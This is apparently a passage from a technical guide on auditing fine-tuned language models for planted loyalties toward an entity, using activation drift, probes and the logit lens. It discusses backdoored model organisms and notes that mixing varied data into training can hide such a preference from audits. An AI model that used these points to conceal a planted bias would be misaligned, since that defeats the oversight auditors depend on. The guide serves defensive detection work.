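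The choice between cosine and Euclidean distance can change the result a lot. Haselhorst and colleagues scored prompts with both in tests of activation-matched fine-tuning. On a model with a hidden behaviour about Harry Potter, cosine distance gave a ranking quality of 0.78 and Euclidean distance 0.48, where 1 is perfect. On the Chinese model Qwen2.5, which they tested for political censorship, Euclidean distance scored 0.54 and cosine distance 0.30.

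In both measures, a few coordinates with extreme values can determine nearly the whole result. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) documented this in four older language models, where often only one to three coordinates were responsible. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. With the most dominant coordinate removed from that layer, cosine similarities between words explained only 3% of the variation in the original similarities. Setting the dominant coordinates to zero affected the models' predictions much less than their influence on similarity would suggest.

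In an audit, a 1% change in a coordinate of 180 is a difference of 1.8, more than twice the typical spread of an ordinary coordinate, so Euclidean distance could mostly reflect that one coordinate. With cosine distance, the extreme coordinate can also hide changes in the others. If both activations in the first version of the worked example, (3, 4) and (3.6, 4.2), had a third coordinate of 180, the cosine distance between them would fall from 0.002 to 0.000006.

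Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought the similarities closer to human judgements of which words are alike. An auditor can similarly divide each coordinate of the drift by how much that coordinate varies from name to name.

Mahalanobis distance extends this from single coordinates to directions that combine several. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the drift across entities, which records how much the drift varies in every direction. The distance is

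$$D(e) = \sqrt{r(e)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,r(e)}$$

Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to movement in directions where the amount of movement varies widely between names, perhaps because some names are more frequent than others. Suppose the drift has a standard deviation of 0.2 in the first coordinate and 0.05 in the second, with no correlation. The remainder (0.2, 0.1) is one standard deviation out in the first coordinate and two in the second, so its Mahalanobis distance is 2.2. Another entity with the remainder (0.3, 0) has moved further in Euclidean terms, but its Mahalanobis distance is only 1.5.

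This measure exaggerates tiny changes in directions where names hardly vary, and those changes may be noise. It also needs many more entities than dimensions. If the auditor includes an entity's own drift when computing $\Sigma$ from $n$ entities, the squared distance can't exceed $(n-1)^2/n$, however far the entity has moved. With 5,000 entities and 4,096 dimensions, that limit is 4,998, while the average squared distance is about 4,095. After taking square roots, even a principal that had moved very far would be only about 10% further away than a typical name.

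Estimating $\Sigma$ from the other names removes the limit, and adding several thousand ordinary names steadies the estimate. The auditor can also blend the covariance with a plain multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\Sigma_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\Sigma + \lambda\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{d}\,I$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of the variances. At $\lambda = 1$ the ranking is the same as with Euclidean distance. To choose $\lambda$, the auditor can add an artificial change to the recorded activations of some ordinary names and see which value ranks those names highest.

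| Measure | Remainder (0.2, 0.1) in the worked example | What it overstates |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.22 | Names and layers with long activations |
| Distance relative to length | 4.5% | Names with short activations |
| Cosine distance | 0.0002 | Changes of direction compared with changes of length, and changes in a few extreme coordinates |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.2 | Small changes where names hardly vary |

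I'd expect no single measure to win on every model; so much is clear from the tests on hidden behaviours.

Mahalanobis distance with a blended covariance is a sensible default, with standardised Euclidean distance as a check. The auditor should choose the measures before looking at any names, because each extra measure gives an entity unrelated to the planted preference another chance to rank first.

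A model's representations can move a long way without its behaviour changing much. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning a language model that writes by filling in masked words. When the model was trained on maths problems, one method moved its hidden states further from the original's than the other did. Yet both fine-tuned models scored within about half a point of the original's 57.4% on a general knowledge test.

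### Which layers to use

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a change at one layer usually carries over into the next, and later layers add their own changes. Movement therefore tends to grow with depth. *DeformAr* (2025) compared word representations before and after fine-tuning a model to find names in text. The vectors entering the first layer barely moved, but in the last layer the cosine similarity for some Arabic words fell as low as 0.02. The strongly affected words included "King", which is frequent and appears in several kinds of name.

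*Personality Vector* (2025) found a similar pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to show particular personality traits. On a personality questionnaire, the fine-tuned model's representations grew steadily less similar to the original model's with depth, with larger drops after layer 16. On maths problems, the two models' representations did not differ significantly. A trained disposition may thus show up in the representations only on prompts that elicit it.

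The last layers aren't necessarily the best place to look, even though representations move most there. In *FisherEdit*, the difference between two editing methods was clear at layer 4 and weaker at layer 8, where the representations already carried the effects of earlier edits. Minder and colleagues tested four depths and found that words related to the fine-tuning were easiest to read off the activation difference in the last layer, but adding the difference to the model's activations changed its writing most effectively at the middle layer. The studies of factual recall also place most of the information about a name in the first half of the model, so the layers from about a quarter to three quarters of the way through are a reasonable choice.

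The auditor can combine distances from different layers but shouldn't average the drift vectors. As Petrowitsch and colleagues explain, each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, so the same coordinate can mean different things at layers 10 and 20. Haselhorst and colleagues add up the distances over all layers, which gives the most weight to layers with long activations when the distance is Euclidean. Dividing each entity's distance by the median distance at that layer gives the layers similar weight. An entity that moved three times as far as the median name at every layer of the band then scores 3.

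Averaging over the band of layers can dilute a change confined to one or two of them. Using each name's highest score across layers would detect such a change, but it would also give every ordinary name many chances to score unusually high, so the later statistical test has to apply the same rule to all names.

### When subtraction makes sense

Subtracting one model's activation from another's assumes that the two models use the same coordinate system. Suppose a second model represents every name as the reference does, but rotated by 90 degrees. The reference's (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3), and the difference is (−7, −1). This difference is longer than the original vector, although the relations between names are the same in both models.

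Fine-tuning largely preserves the coordinate system of a model's activations. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. It computed a direction associated with backtracking separately in a base model and in a version fine-tuned for reasoning. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, whereas two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to zero. Adding the base model's direction to the fine-tuned model's activations made the fine-tuned model backtrack about as reliably as adding its own direction did.

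However, neither direction made the base model backtrack. Fine-tuning had changed how the model used an existing representation more than it had changed the representation itself. A planted loyalty that worked the same way would cause little entity drift at the principal's name.

Separately trained models can differ by an arbitrary rotation. Linguists met this problem when they compared word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words according to the company they keep, from texts of different periods. *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016) points out that such a rotation leaves the similarities between words of one period unchanged but makes it impossible to compare a word with itself across periods. The remedy, orthogonal Procrustes alignment, finds the rotation or reflection that brings the two sets of vectors as close together as possible. If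 the columns of $A$ hold the older vectors and those of $B$ the newer ones, it solves

$$Q^{*} = \arg\min_{Q^{\top}Q = I} \lVert QA - B \rVert_F$$

where the double bars with the subscript $F$ stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition, which writes $BA^{\top}$ as $U S V^{\top}$, with $U$ and $V$ orthogonal and $S$ diagonal. Then $Q^{*} = UV^{\top}$.

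After the alignment, linguists rank words by the cosine distance between their two vectors, and the words with the largest distances have probably changed in meaning. *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change* (2021) describes this as the predominant approach in its field. An entity audit ranks names in much the same way.

The words used to fit the rotation matter, because the fit can hide the change that the ranking should reveal. *Fake it Till You Make It* (2021) gives the example of "bit", which gained the sense of a binary digit. In one alignment, its cosine distance between periods was 0.40, about the same as the 0.41 for "bag", which had kept its meaning. Fitting the rotation on carefully selected stable words separated the two. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), a study of change in Sinhala, fitted its alignment on 210 anchor words.

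For activations with 4,096 dimensions, 210 anchors would be far too few, because a rotation in that space has about 8.4 million free parameters and can match a small set of anchors closely whether or not the models agree elsewhere. The auditor can instead fit the alignment on as many tokens of ordinary text as needed, leaving out passages that mention candidate entities so that the principal doesn't influence the fit.

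Procrustes alignment can also test whether a fine-tuned pair shares a coordinate system. The auditor fits the rotation $Q$ on one set of ordinary texts, then checks on another set whether applying it makes the differences between the two models' activations much smaller than plain subtraction does. If the differences barely shrink, the models share a coordinate system for practical purposes.

Models of different sizes or families need a more flexible map, because their vectors may not have the same number of dimensions. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used affine maps, which multiply a vector by a matrix and add a constant, in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. Classifiers and steering directions transferred well between models of different sizes, although some kinds of feature transferred better than others. With such a map, an unusual remainder at a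 name may come from a poor fit there rather than a planted preference.

Comparing similarities does not require the two models to share axes. The auditor computes how similar each name is to every other name within each model, then compares the two lists. Sakata and colleagues did this for whole sets of entities and found that Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral organise them more like one another than like the older GPT-2. A name whose nearest neighbours differ greatly between the suspect and reference models would be worth examining. However, ordinary differences between model families would probably hide a modest preference.

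### Activation differences on unrelated text

The strongest evidence that activation differences carry readable information comes from the Activation Difference Lens of Minder and colleagues. Their method, which doesn't use names, runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, takes the difference between their middle-layer activations, and averages it separately for each of the first five tokens. The resulting vectors can be turned into lists of words. Adding them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes pushes its answers towards the subject of its fine-tuning.

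The experiments covered 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, six had learned to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and one had learned to love cats from sequences of numbers. A GPT-5 agent received the lens's results, could ask the models five questions, and then described what the fine-tuning was about. A second model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5.

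With the lens, the agent identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the lens did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the lens gave a detailed description, graded 4 or more, for 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the agent without it. With the lens and no questions, the agent still identified the broad subject for 82%, including the cat organism.

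The likely reason is overfitting. Every training document was about the same subject, so the model could improve its predictions by representing that subject whatever the text. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the difference vector with the original model's value. This made the models worse at predicting their training documents. On ordinary text, the Qwen and Llama models improved, while the small Gemma model became slightly worse.

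A constant bias of this kind appears even on text unrelated to the training subject, so it should also appear at nearly every name on the auditor's list, as a common shift. Subtracting that shift would remove most of what the lens reads. For example, if a model is fine-tuned only on documents praising one company, its activations might lean towards that company at every name. At the company's own name they might move no further than elsewhere, because the reference model already represents the company there. An auditor who looked only at what remains after the subtraction could miss the principal, although the common shift might identify it. The auditor should therefore keep the common shift and decode it into words separately.

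The reverse case is a bigger problem for the lens. When Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training data, the bias shrank. In the Llama model, one unrelated document for every ten on the subject was enough to reduce it to the baseline. With equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer reliably name the subject that any model in that experiment had been trained on, although the models kept much of what they had learned. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. An attacker who hides a loyalty among varied, legitimate training data would probably leave a weak common shift as well.

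Entity drift might still work when unrelated text is mixed into the training data. The mixing removes the model's incentive to represent the principal all the time, but it may not remove the change in representation at the principal's name. The 33 model organisms can't be used to test this, because none had learned to favour a particular person, company or state.

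## Using probes to test for sentiment and trust toward the entity

The distance between two models' representations of a name doesn't show why they differ. A suspect model trained on a year of news about a company will represent it differently from the reference, and so will a model that an attacker has trained to favour it. The auditor therefore also uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from an activation, to test whether the activation has moved toward approval or trust. The probe measures only attitude, since a model may represent an entity favourably without ever acting in its favour.

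### Directions for sentiment, emotion and trust

A linear probe works only if the model represents approval similarly across topics. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found early evidence of this in two families of small open models, GPT-2 and Pythia (*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, 2023). They wrote film reviews from a template, with positive adjectives ("incredible") or negative ones ("horrible"), and recorded the activation at the adjective. They then used five methods to find a direction separating the two groups, ranging from subtracting one group's average from the other's to training a classifier. In the smallest GPT-2, the cosine similarities between the five directions were 0.73 to 0.99.

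In one study, researchers tested whether a model uses a sentiment direction by taking pairs of real film-review phrases and swapping only the part of the activation along that direction. Swapping along a direction optimised to change the model's verdict flipped it in 53.5% of cases, compared with 16.8% for a direction from logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, and 0.6% for a random direction. An ordinary sentiment probe therefore probably captures only part of what the model relies on.

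Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did similar work at Anthropic on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions to get a vector for each one. They also had the model choose between activities in pairs drawn from a set of 64, and scored each activity by how often the model chose it. The activation along the "blissful" vector at the words describing an activity correlated with that score at 0.71, and the activation along the "hostile" vector at −0.74. Adding the "blissful" vector at those words raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303, on a scale where the most and least preferred activities were nearly 1,900 points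 apart. What the model represents at a phrase can therefore influence how it treats the thing described, and the same may be true of names.

Liao and Cao (2026) ran the most relevant experiment on trust. In *Brand-as-Memory*, they gave vision-language models the same neutral articles under eight different news mastheads and asked whether the source was credible. For The New York Times, one 7-billion-parameter model gave "yes" more than 500 times the probability of "no". For the National Enquirer, "no" was about 100 times as probable as "yes". The model's ranking of the eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with that of a professional rating service, though it overrated the Daily Mail. Liao and Cao then copied activations from one masthead's run into another's. Copying them in the first 60% of the layers barely changed the verdict, but the effect began to rise sharply about two thirds of the way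 through the model.

Trust in a source differs from deference to the user. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note to trivia questions in which either a "verified source" or a self-described expert user endorsed a wrong answer. In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction from the activations cut agreement with the source by 70 percentage points and agreement with the user by 17. Removing the user direction cut agreement with the source by 11 points and agreement with the user by 42. An auditor who suspects that a model has learned to believe everything a particular ministry says should therefore train the probe on reliable and unreliable sources, because a general measure of agreeableness could miss the change.

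Fine-tuning can also change a model's trust in a whole category of people. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents that described users of AI assistants as mostly helpful or mostly exploitative. The copies then played a game in which they could send up to \$10 to a partner who might return some of it. Those trained on the documents about exploitative users sent \$0.08 to a person with a bad record and \$7.19 to a random device with the same record.

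Part of such a change could come from a shift in the assistant's persona, the character the model plays. Researchers measure this shift with the assistant axis, which is the model's average activation when it plays its usual assistant character minus its average when it plays other characters. When Kumar and colleagues limited how far the fine-tuned copies drifted along this axis, most of the difference in trust remained. Kumar and Chopra remove any part of their authority direction that lies along the axis, and an auditor can do the same with a trust probe.

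### Training the probe

The auditor writes pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they praise or blame the entity, or in whether they call it reliable. The judgement has to come before the entity's name, because the activation at the name can't reflect later words.

| Property | Positive version | Negative version |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | "Everyone at the dinner spoke warmly of the politician Emmanuel Macron" | "Everyone at the dinner spoke bitterly of the politician Emmanuel Macron" |
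| Trust | "The figures came from a source that rarely makes mistakes, the company Siemens" | "The figures came from a source that often makes mistakes, the company Siemens" |

Every entity appears in both versions, so the probe can't use the name to predict the label. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) gives an automated agent a similar procedure with 25 pairs. The two members of each pair differ only in the concept, while grammar and subject vary from pair to pair.

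Variation in tone also matters, because a probe trained only on formal sentences would partly learn how formal writing expresses approval. For *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote good and bad versions of 221 events, each in four tones and for four kinds of reader. Averaged over many events, the difference between the representations of the good and bad versions pointed in almost the same direction in every tone, with median cosine similarities of at least 0.95. In a single pair, however, that shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Much of the rest varied systematically with tone and audience.

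A workable set has 300 entities that nobody suspects and 40 sentence pairs, which makes 24,000 sentences. The auditor runs them through the reference model only, trains the probe on 240 entities and 30 pairs, and tests it on the other 60 entities with the other ten pairs to see whether it works when both the names and the wording are new. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A useless probe gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

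Logistic regression finds a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ such that the score

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

is positive for praise and negative for blame. The auditor first standardises each coordinate of the activation $h$, so that a few huge ones don't dominate, then divides each fitted weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, which gives a $w$ that works on raw activations.

A simpler option is to set $w$ to the difference between the two groups' averages. Tigges and colleagues got nearly the same direction with both methods. The directions differed more in Tam (2026). *The Amplifying Mirror* used Llama 3.1 8B to separate tweets by Republican and Democratic members of the US Congress, and at layer 18 the trained probe reached an AUC of 0.945, compared with 0.715 for the difference in averages. The auditor can test both methods on the entities left out of training.

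The auditor can choose the layer with the same held-out approach, using only training entities. In Tigges and colleagues' work, directions from the middle layers carried over best to real reviews, while Sofroniew and colleagues mostly worked with layers about two thirds of the way through the model. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, also found that emotion representations are concentrated in particular regions of a model.

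### Why the score is a projection of the drift

The auditor now applies the same $w$ and $b$, unchanged, to both models' activations on the audit's ordinary prompts. For entity $e$ over $P$ prompts, the change in score is

$$\Delta s(e) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\left[\left(w \cdot h^{S}(e,p) + b\right) - \left(w \cdot h^{R}(e,p) + b\right)\right]$$

The offset $b$ cancels, and $w$ is the same in every term, so it moves outside the sum:

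$$\Delta s(e) = w \cdot \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\left[h^{S}(e,p) - h^{R}(e,p)\right] = w \cdot d(e)$$

The change in score is the entity drift multiplied by the probe's weights. The auditor then subtracts the median change over all entities:

$$a(e) = w \cdot d(e) - \operatorname{median}_{e'}\left[w \cdot d(e')\right]$$

Subtracting the common shift from the drift before applying the probe does not change the ranking, because it changes every name's score by the same amount.

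In the two-dimensional example, an entity's remainder after subtracting the common shift was (0.2, 0.1), with length 0.22. If the approval direction $w$ is (0.8, 0.6), the entity's score rises by 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.22, so nearly all of the movement is toward approval. Another entity with the remainder (−0.12, 0.16) has moved almost as far, 0.20, but its score doesn't change because it moved at right angles to $w$.

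The probe therefore measures one component of a vector that the auditor has already measured, so a large distance and a large rise in approval for the same entity aren't independent evidence. Anything that lengthened the drift, such as a year of news or an odd prompt, could also have changed the score. The auditor can calculate what fraction of the remainder's length lies along $w$. With 4,096 dimensions, a random vector would typically have about 1/64 of its length, or 1.6%, along any given direction. Activations don't spread evenly in all directions, so a better baseline is the fraction along directions that the auditor finds in the same way but from irrelevant labels, such as whether the sentence mentions a weekday.

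The probe is more sensitive than distance if the preference lies along $w$. Suppose again that single-prompt differences vary independently in each of 4,096 coordinates, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaged over 40 prompts, the noise along a unit vector has a standard deviation of 0.016, so a real movement of 0.1 toward approval is about six standard deviations. The same movement adds 0.01 to the squared Euclidean distance, but noise adds about 1.02 and varies by about 0.02 from name to name, so distance would miss the movement.

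### Whether the probe still works in the suspect model

Applying one fixed probe to both models assumes that fine-tuning has left the approval direction roughly where it was. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this for probes that detect harmful requests. Tsatsos trained each probe on a base model and applied it unchanged to a chat model and a reasoning model derived from that base. The reasoning model was made by distillation, which here means fine-tuning on answers written by a stronger model. Distillation rotated the direction separating safe from unsafe requests by 30 to 35 degrees, and the table gives the corresponding AUCs.

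| Base model | Probe on the base model | Same probe on the successor | Probe refitted on the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |

The fixed probe lost almost no accuracy. Tsatsos also built directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". These rotated by comparable amounts, and the size of the rotation didn't predict the change in accuracy. A truth probe also transferred to fine-tuned models in the *Social Priors* experiments. Kumar and colleagues fitted it on the original Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and translations, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned copies. In each copy, the probe scored the claims about AI users from that copy's training documents as more true than the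 competing claims.

The AUC only compares examples within one model. If fine-tuning raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but every entity would seem to have gained approval. Something like this happened in Tsatsos's experiments. With the same probe and threshold, 29% to 42% of a set of harmless but alarming-sounding requests were flagged as unsafe in the base models, and 38% to 68% in the distilled models. This is one reason to subtract the median. The other is Minder and colleagues' finding that narrow fine-tuning shifts activations even on unrelated text.

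Subtracting one median from all entities isn't always enough. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had learned hidden behaviours from invented documents, and used probes to measure how strongly the models represented unrelated entities as real. In Qwen3-14B, the average reading fell from 76% to 60% for real entities and rose from 45% to 50% for made-up ones. An auditor who subtracted one median from both groups would see a spurious gain for the obscure names. Using separate medians for well-known and unknown names, and for each type of entity, corrects for this. The paper also tested how well a fixed probe from the original model still separated real entities from fictional ones. Its AUC dropped from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B but only to 0.82 on Llama-3.3-70B, so the auditor has to repeat the test on held-out entities in the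 suspect model before trusting its scores.

If the fixed probe fails that test, the auditor can refit it on the suspect model's own activations for the same training sentences. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compared a fixed probe with one refitted at each checkpoint, using both to decode which task a text had assigned to whom. The two probes' accuracy changed differently during post-training, which follows a model's initial training on general text. A poor result from the fixed probe may therefore mean only that the representation has changed.

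Refitting tolerates a rotated direction, but the two models' scores no longer share a scale. With weights $w_R$ and $w_S$ for the two models, the change in score for an average activation becomes

$$\Delta s(e) = w_R \cdot d(e) + (w_S - w_R) \cdot h^{S}(e) + (b_S - b_R)$$

The last term is the same for every name, so subtracting the median removes it. The middle term differs from name to name for reasons unrelated to movement. If the refitted weights are 10% larger, an entity that scored 2.0 seems to gain 0.2 and one that scored 0.5 seems to gain 0.05, so the entities that the reference already favoured appear to have risen most.

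The auditor can reduce the problem by converting scores to ranks, or to standard deviations from the mean, within each model. However, a principal already near the top can't rise much in rank. The auditor can also apply the refitted probe to both models, which gives $w_S \cdot d(e)$ on one common scale. If an entity gains under both $w_R$ and $w_S$, the gain is not due to the choice of probe.

### Sentiment in the text and attitude toward the entity

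A probe trained on praise and blame learns to detect what the surrounding words imply about the entity, but the auditor wants to know what the model itself contributes when the words are neutral. The activation at a name contains both. In one experiment, Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia stories containing phrases such as "John loves parties" and "Mark hates parties", followed by a question about one of the two. Information about the preference accumulated at the comma or full stop after the phrase, and later at the repeated name, so the activation at the repeated "John" included what the text had reported about him.

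Subtraction removes most of this effect because both models read the same sentence. If fine-tuning has made the suspect respond more strongly to praise, subtraction doesn't remove that difference, but it raises the scores of all names in the praising sentences, so subtracting the median does. Neutral sentences are still the safest basis for the main comparison. *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, a study of how models express emotion, took the same precaution. Its input texts contain no emotion words, so any difference in activation has to come from the emotion the model is expressing.

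Sentences that praise or blame an entity could reveal a preference that neutral sentences miss. A model that favours its principal might discount criticism, in which case the probe's score at the principal's name would fall less than usual after a phrase like "spoke bitterly of".

Negative sentiment can also come from events. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their emotion vectors follow whatever emotion is relevant at the current token and don't persistently track any one person's or thing's state. If the suspect has read about an earthquake in Nepal, sadness and fear may show up at "Nepal" without any hostility to the country. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds, in its account of the same research, that the model represents the present speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's. Training sentences should therefore evaluate the entity, not describe a cheerful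 or angry narrator. In the Nepal case, a trust probe would probably show little change, which is one reason to run both probes.

A more direct way to read attitude is to train on the reference model's own opinions. The auditor asks the reference whether each of several hundred ordinary entities is trustworthy, records the log-odds of "yes" over "no", and fits a regression that predicts this number from the activation at the name in a neutral sentence. Liao and Cao did something similar with their news outlets, but used the activation at the last token of the prompt. They tested their regression on outlets held out of training one at a time, and at its best layer it explained 79% of the variation in the credibility verdicts. They had only eight outlets, so an auditor with thousands of names would have far more data. The drawback is that each name now has a single label, so the regression can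 rely on anything that correlates with a good reputation instead of on the reputation itself.

### When a probe misleads

Fame is the property a probe is most likely to pick up instead of sentiment or trust. Liao and Cao trained a classifier to separate four reputable outlets from four disreputable ones. It was perfect at every layer, even the first, where the model has hardly processed the names, because it had learned the spelling of the eight brands. When they gave the outlets arbitrary labels, a probe still reached an accuracy of 0.64. An auditor can run the same control with random labels, and can check whether scores in the reference model rise with the number of times a name occurs in training text. Invented names should score near the middle.

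If the blaming sentences are all about fraud and the praising ones about prizes, the probe may learn topic instead of approval and rate a fraud investigator badly. Tsatsos compared the harmful-request probes with a classifier that uses only the text. On a test set with alarming words in both safe and unsafe requests ("How can I kill a Python process?"), the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the text classifier's. On requests from another source, it was 0.03 to 0.20 higher. The auditor can follow the first test set's design and write pairs that share a topic, such as "After the fraud trial, the court cleared the company Siemens" and "After the fraud trial, the court convicted the company Siemens".

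Scores can also follow the tone or layout of a prompt. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) trained a probe on activations from one prompt, where it scored between 0.77 and 0.83. After the researchers adapted the prompt to improve the model's answers, the same probe scored between 0.16 and 0.73, and merely padding the prompt to the same length also hurt it. The training sentences should therefore resemble the audit's own prompts in length and form. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), a probe for motives had to meet three conditions, which carry over to approval with little change:

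- It has to work on events that it hasn't seen.
- Adding an irrelevant sentence must not move its reading.
- It must not read a sentence that denies the motive as expressing it.

For approval, the last condition means that "Nobody at the dinner spoke warmly of" should not score as praise. A probe in a very early layer would get many such negations wrong, because GPT-2 needs several layers to process them. In Tigges and colleagues' 27 examples, the sentiment at a negated word such as "doubt" changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on how they found the sentiment direction.

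If there is tone dependence, an entity gains approval only in sentences of one tone, such as enthusiastic ones. The auditor should compute the change in approval separately for each tone and distrust any gain that appears in only one. As with the distance measures, the auditor should choose the probes and layers in advance.

Even a probe that passes all these tests may detect information that the model doesn't use. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which internal components feed a probe and which feed the model's answer, for sentiment and three other concepts. Removing components that fed only the probe collapsed the probe's score but left the model's behaviour nearly unchanged. Removing those that fed only the answer changed the output every time but hardly affected the probe. In Gemma-4, Kumar and Chopra's authority direction tracked whether a source had endorsed an answer but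 did not reliably control whether the model followed it. Adding the direction flipped at most 10.6% of correct answers, and only 1.7% in a repeat run, compared with 58.8% in OLMo-3.1.

To test whether the probe's direction affects the reference model's choices, the auditor adds it to the model's activations at the tokens of an ordinary company's name, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with activities, and asks the model to choose between that company and a competitor. If the direction has an effect, adding it should make the model choose the company more often, and subtracting it should make the model choose the company less often. Random directions of the same length should have neither effect.

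*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) sets the strength by increasing it until the text has clearly changed in tone but still makes sense. The limit can differ between the two signs. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), text pushed toward joy scored 8.45 out of 10 for coherence, while text pushed toward anger scored 2.43 and was mostly profanity. An auditor can't learn anything about approval from a model that rejects a company in that state.

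Pushing a model's activations along the partisan direction can visibly change how it describes a named person. Tam did this while Llama 3.1 completed "Bernie Sanders represents". The model called the senator a champion of the working class when pushed to the left, and wrote of "the radical left" when pushed to the right. With the partisan component removed, it wrote that Sanders represents Vermont in the US Senate. An auditor who finds that a model has become more favourable to a politician should check whether it has also become more favourable to the rest of the party, because a shift along the partisan direction would favour all of its members.

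## Reading the change as words with the logit lens

A probe detects only the property that the auditor trained it on. Suppose an attacker taught the suspect model to see a company as a victim of unfair regulators. The company's name might then score no higher for approval or trust, even though the model would take the company's side in a dispute. To look for changes that nobody anticipated, the auditor can translate the drift at a name into words from the model's vocabulary, which often holds 100,000 to 200,000 tokens.

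### From an activation to a list of words

A language model ends with a fixed calculation. It normalises the last layer's vector and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same calculation to an activation $h$ from a middle layer:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(h))$$

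In most current models, the norm step divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed gain. The matrix then gives one score per token, called a logit, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a tutorial on such methods, describes the result as the token the model would produce if the later layers contributed nothing.

Each row of $W_U$ works like the weights of a probe. The score for "trusted" at "Emmanuel Macron" is high when the activation there points along the row for "trusted". This gives the auditor more than 100,000 probes without training any, but nobody has checked which of them measure an attitude. As with a probe, the change in a word's score is computed from the drift, so it doesn't independently confirm a large distance.

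There are two ways to apply the lens to a pair of models. The auditor can decode each model's activation and subtract the scores, or decode the drift vector itself. They give different lists because of the normalisation. Let $U$ be $W_U$ with the gains included, $\rho_S$ and $\rho_R$ the sizes of the suspect's and the reference's activations, and $d = h^S - h^R$ the difference at one prompt. Subtracting the scores gives

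$$\frac{U h^S}{\rho_S} - \frac{U h^R}{\rho_R} = \frac{U d}{\rho_S} + \left(\frac{1}{\rho_S} - \frac{1}{\rho_R}\right) U h^R$$

Decoding the drift ranks the words by $U d$ alone. If the two activations have the same length, the last term is zero and both methods rank the words identically. If fine-tuning has only made the activation 10% longer, the methods give different results. Normalisation removes the extra length, so subtracting the scores shows no change. The drift, however, is a tenth of the reference's activation, so decoding it lists words the reference already associated with the name, such as "France" and "president", as though they were new.

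Petrowitsch and colleagues rescale every difference vector to the length of a typical activation before decoding it, so a tiny drift made of noise gets scores as high as a large drift. This is fine when the auditor only wants to know what a change is about. To compare scores between entities, the auditor should instead subtract the two models' scores or divide every entity's $U d$ by the same number.

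An audit should pass both models' activations through the reference's output layer, as Petrowitsch and colleagues do, so that a difference can't come from a change in the output layer. They decode the drift only from reference to suspect, which gives the words that became more likely. The opposite direction is also worth decoding in an entity audit, since a loyal model may mainly have become less likely to produce words such as "scandal" and "corrupt".

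### Which words to inspect

One option is to score each entity with a fixed list of evaluative words, perhaps 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable, written before the auditor has seen any results. The score is the average rise of the favourable words minus that of the unfavourable ones. Each word should be a single token in the model's vocabulary, because if the software splits "trustworthy" into "trust" and "worthy", the lens can score only the pieces, and "trust" also begins "trustee". A list of praise would miss a company that the model represents as a victim, so the auditor could add words of grievance, such as "unfairly".

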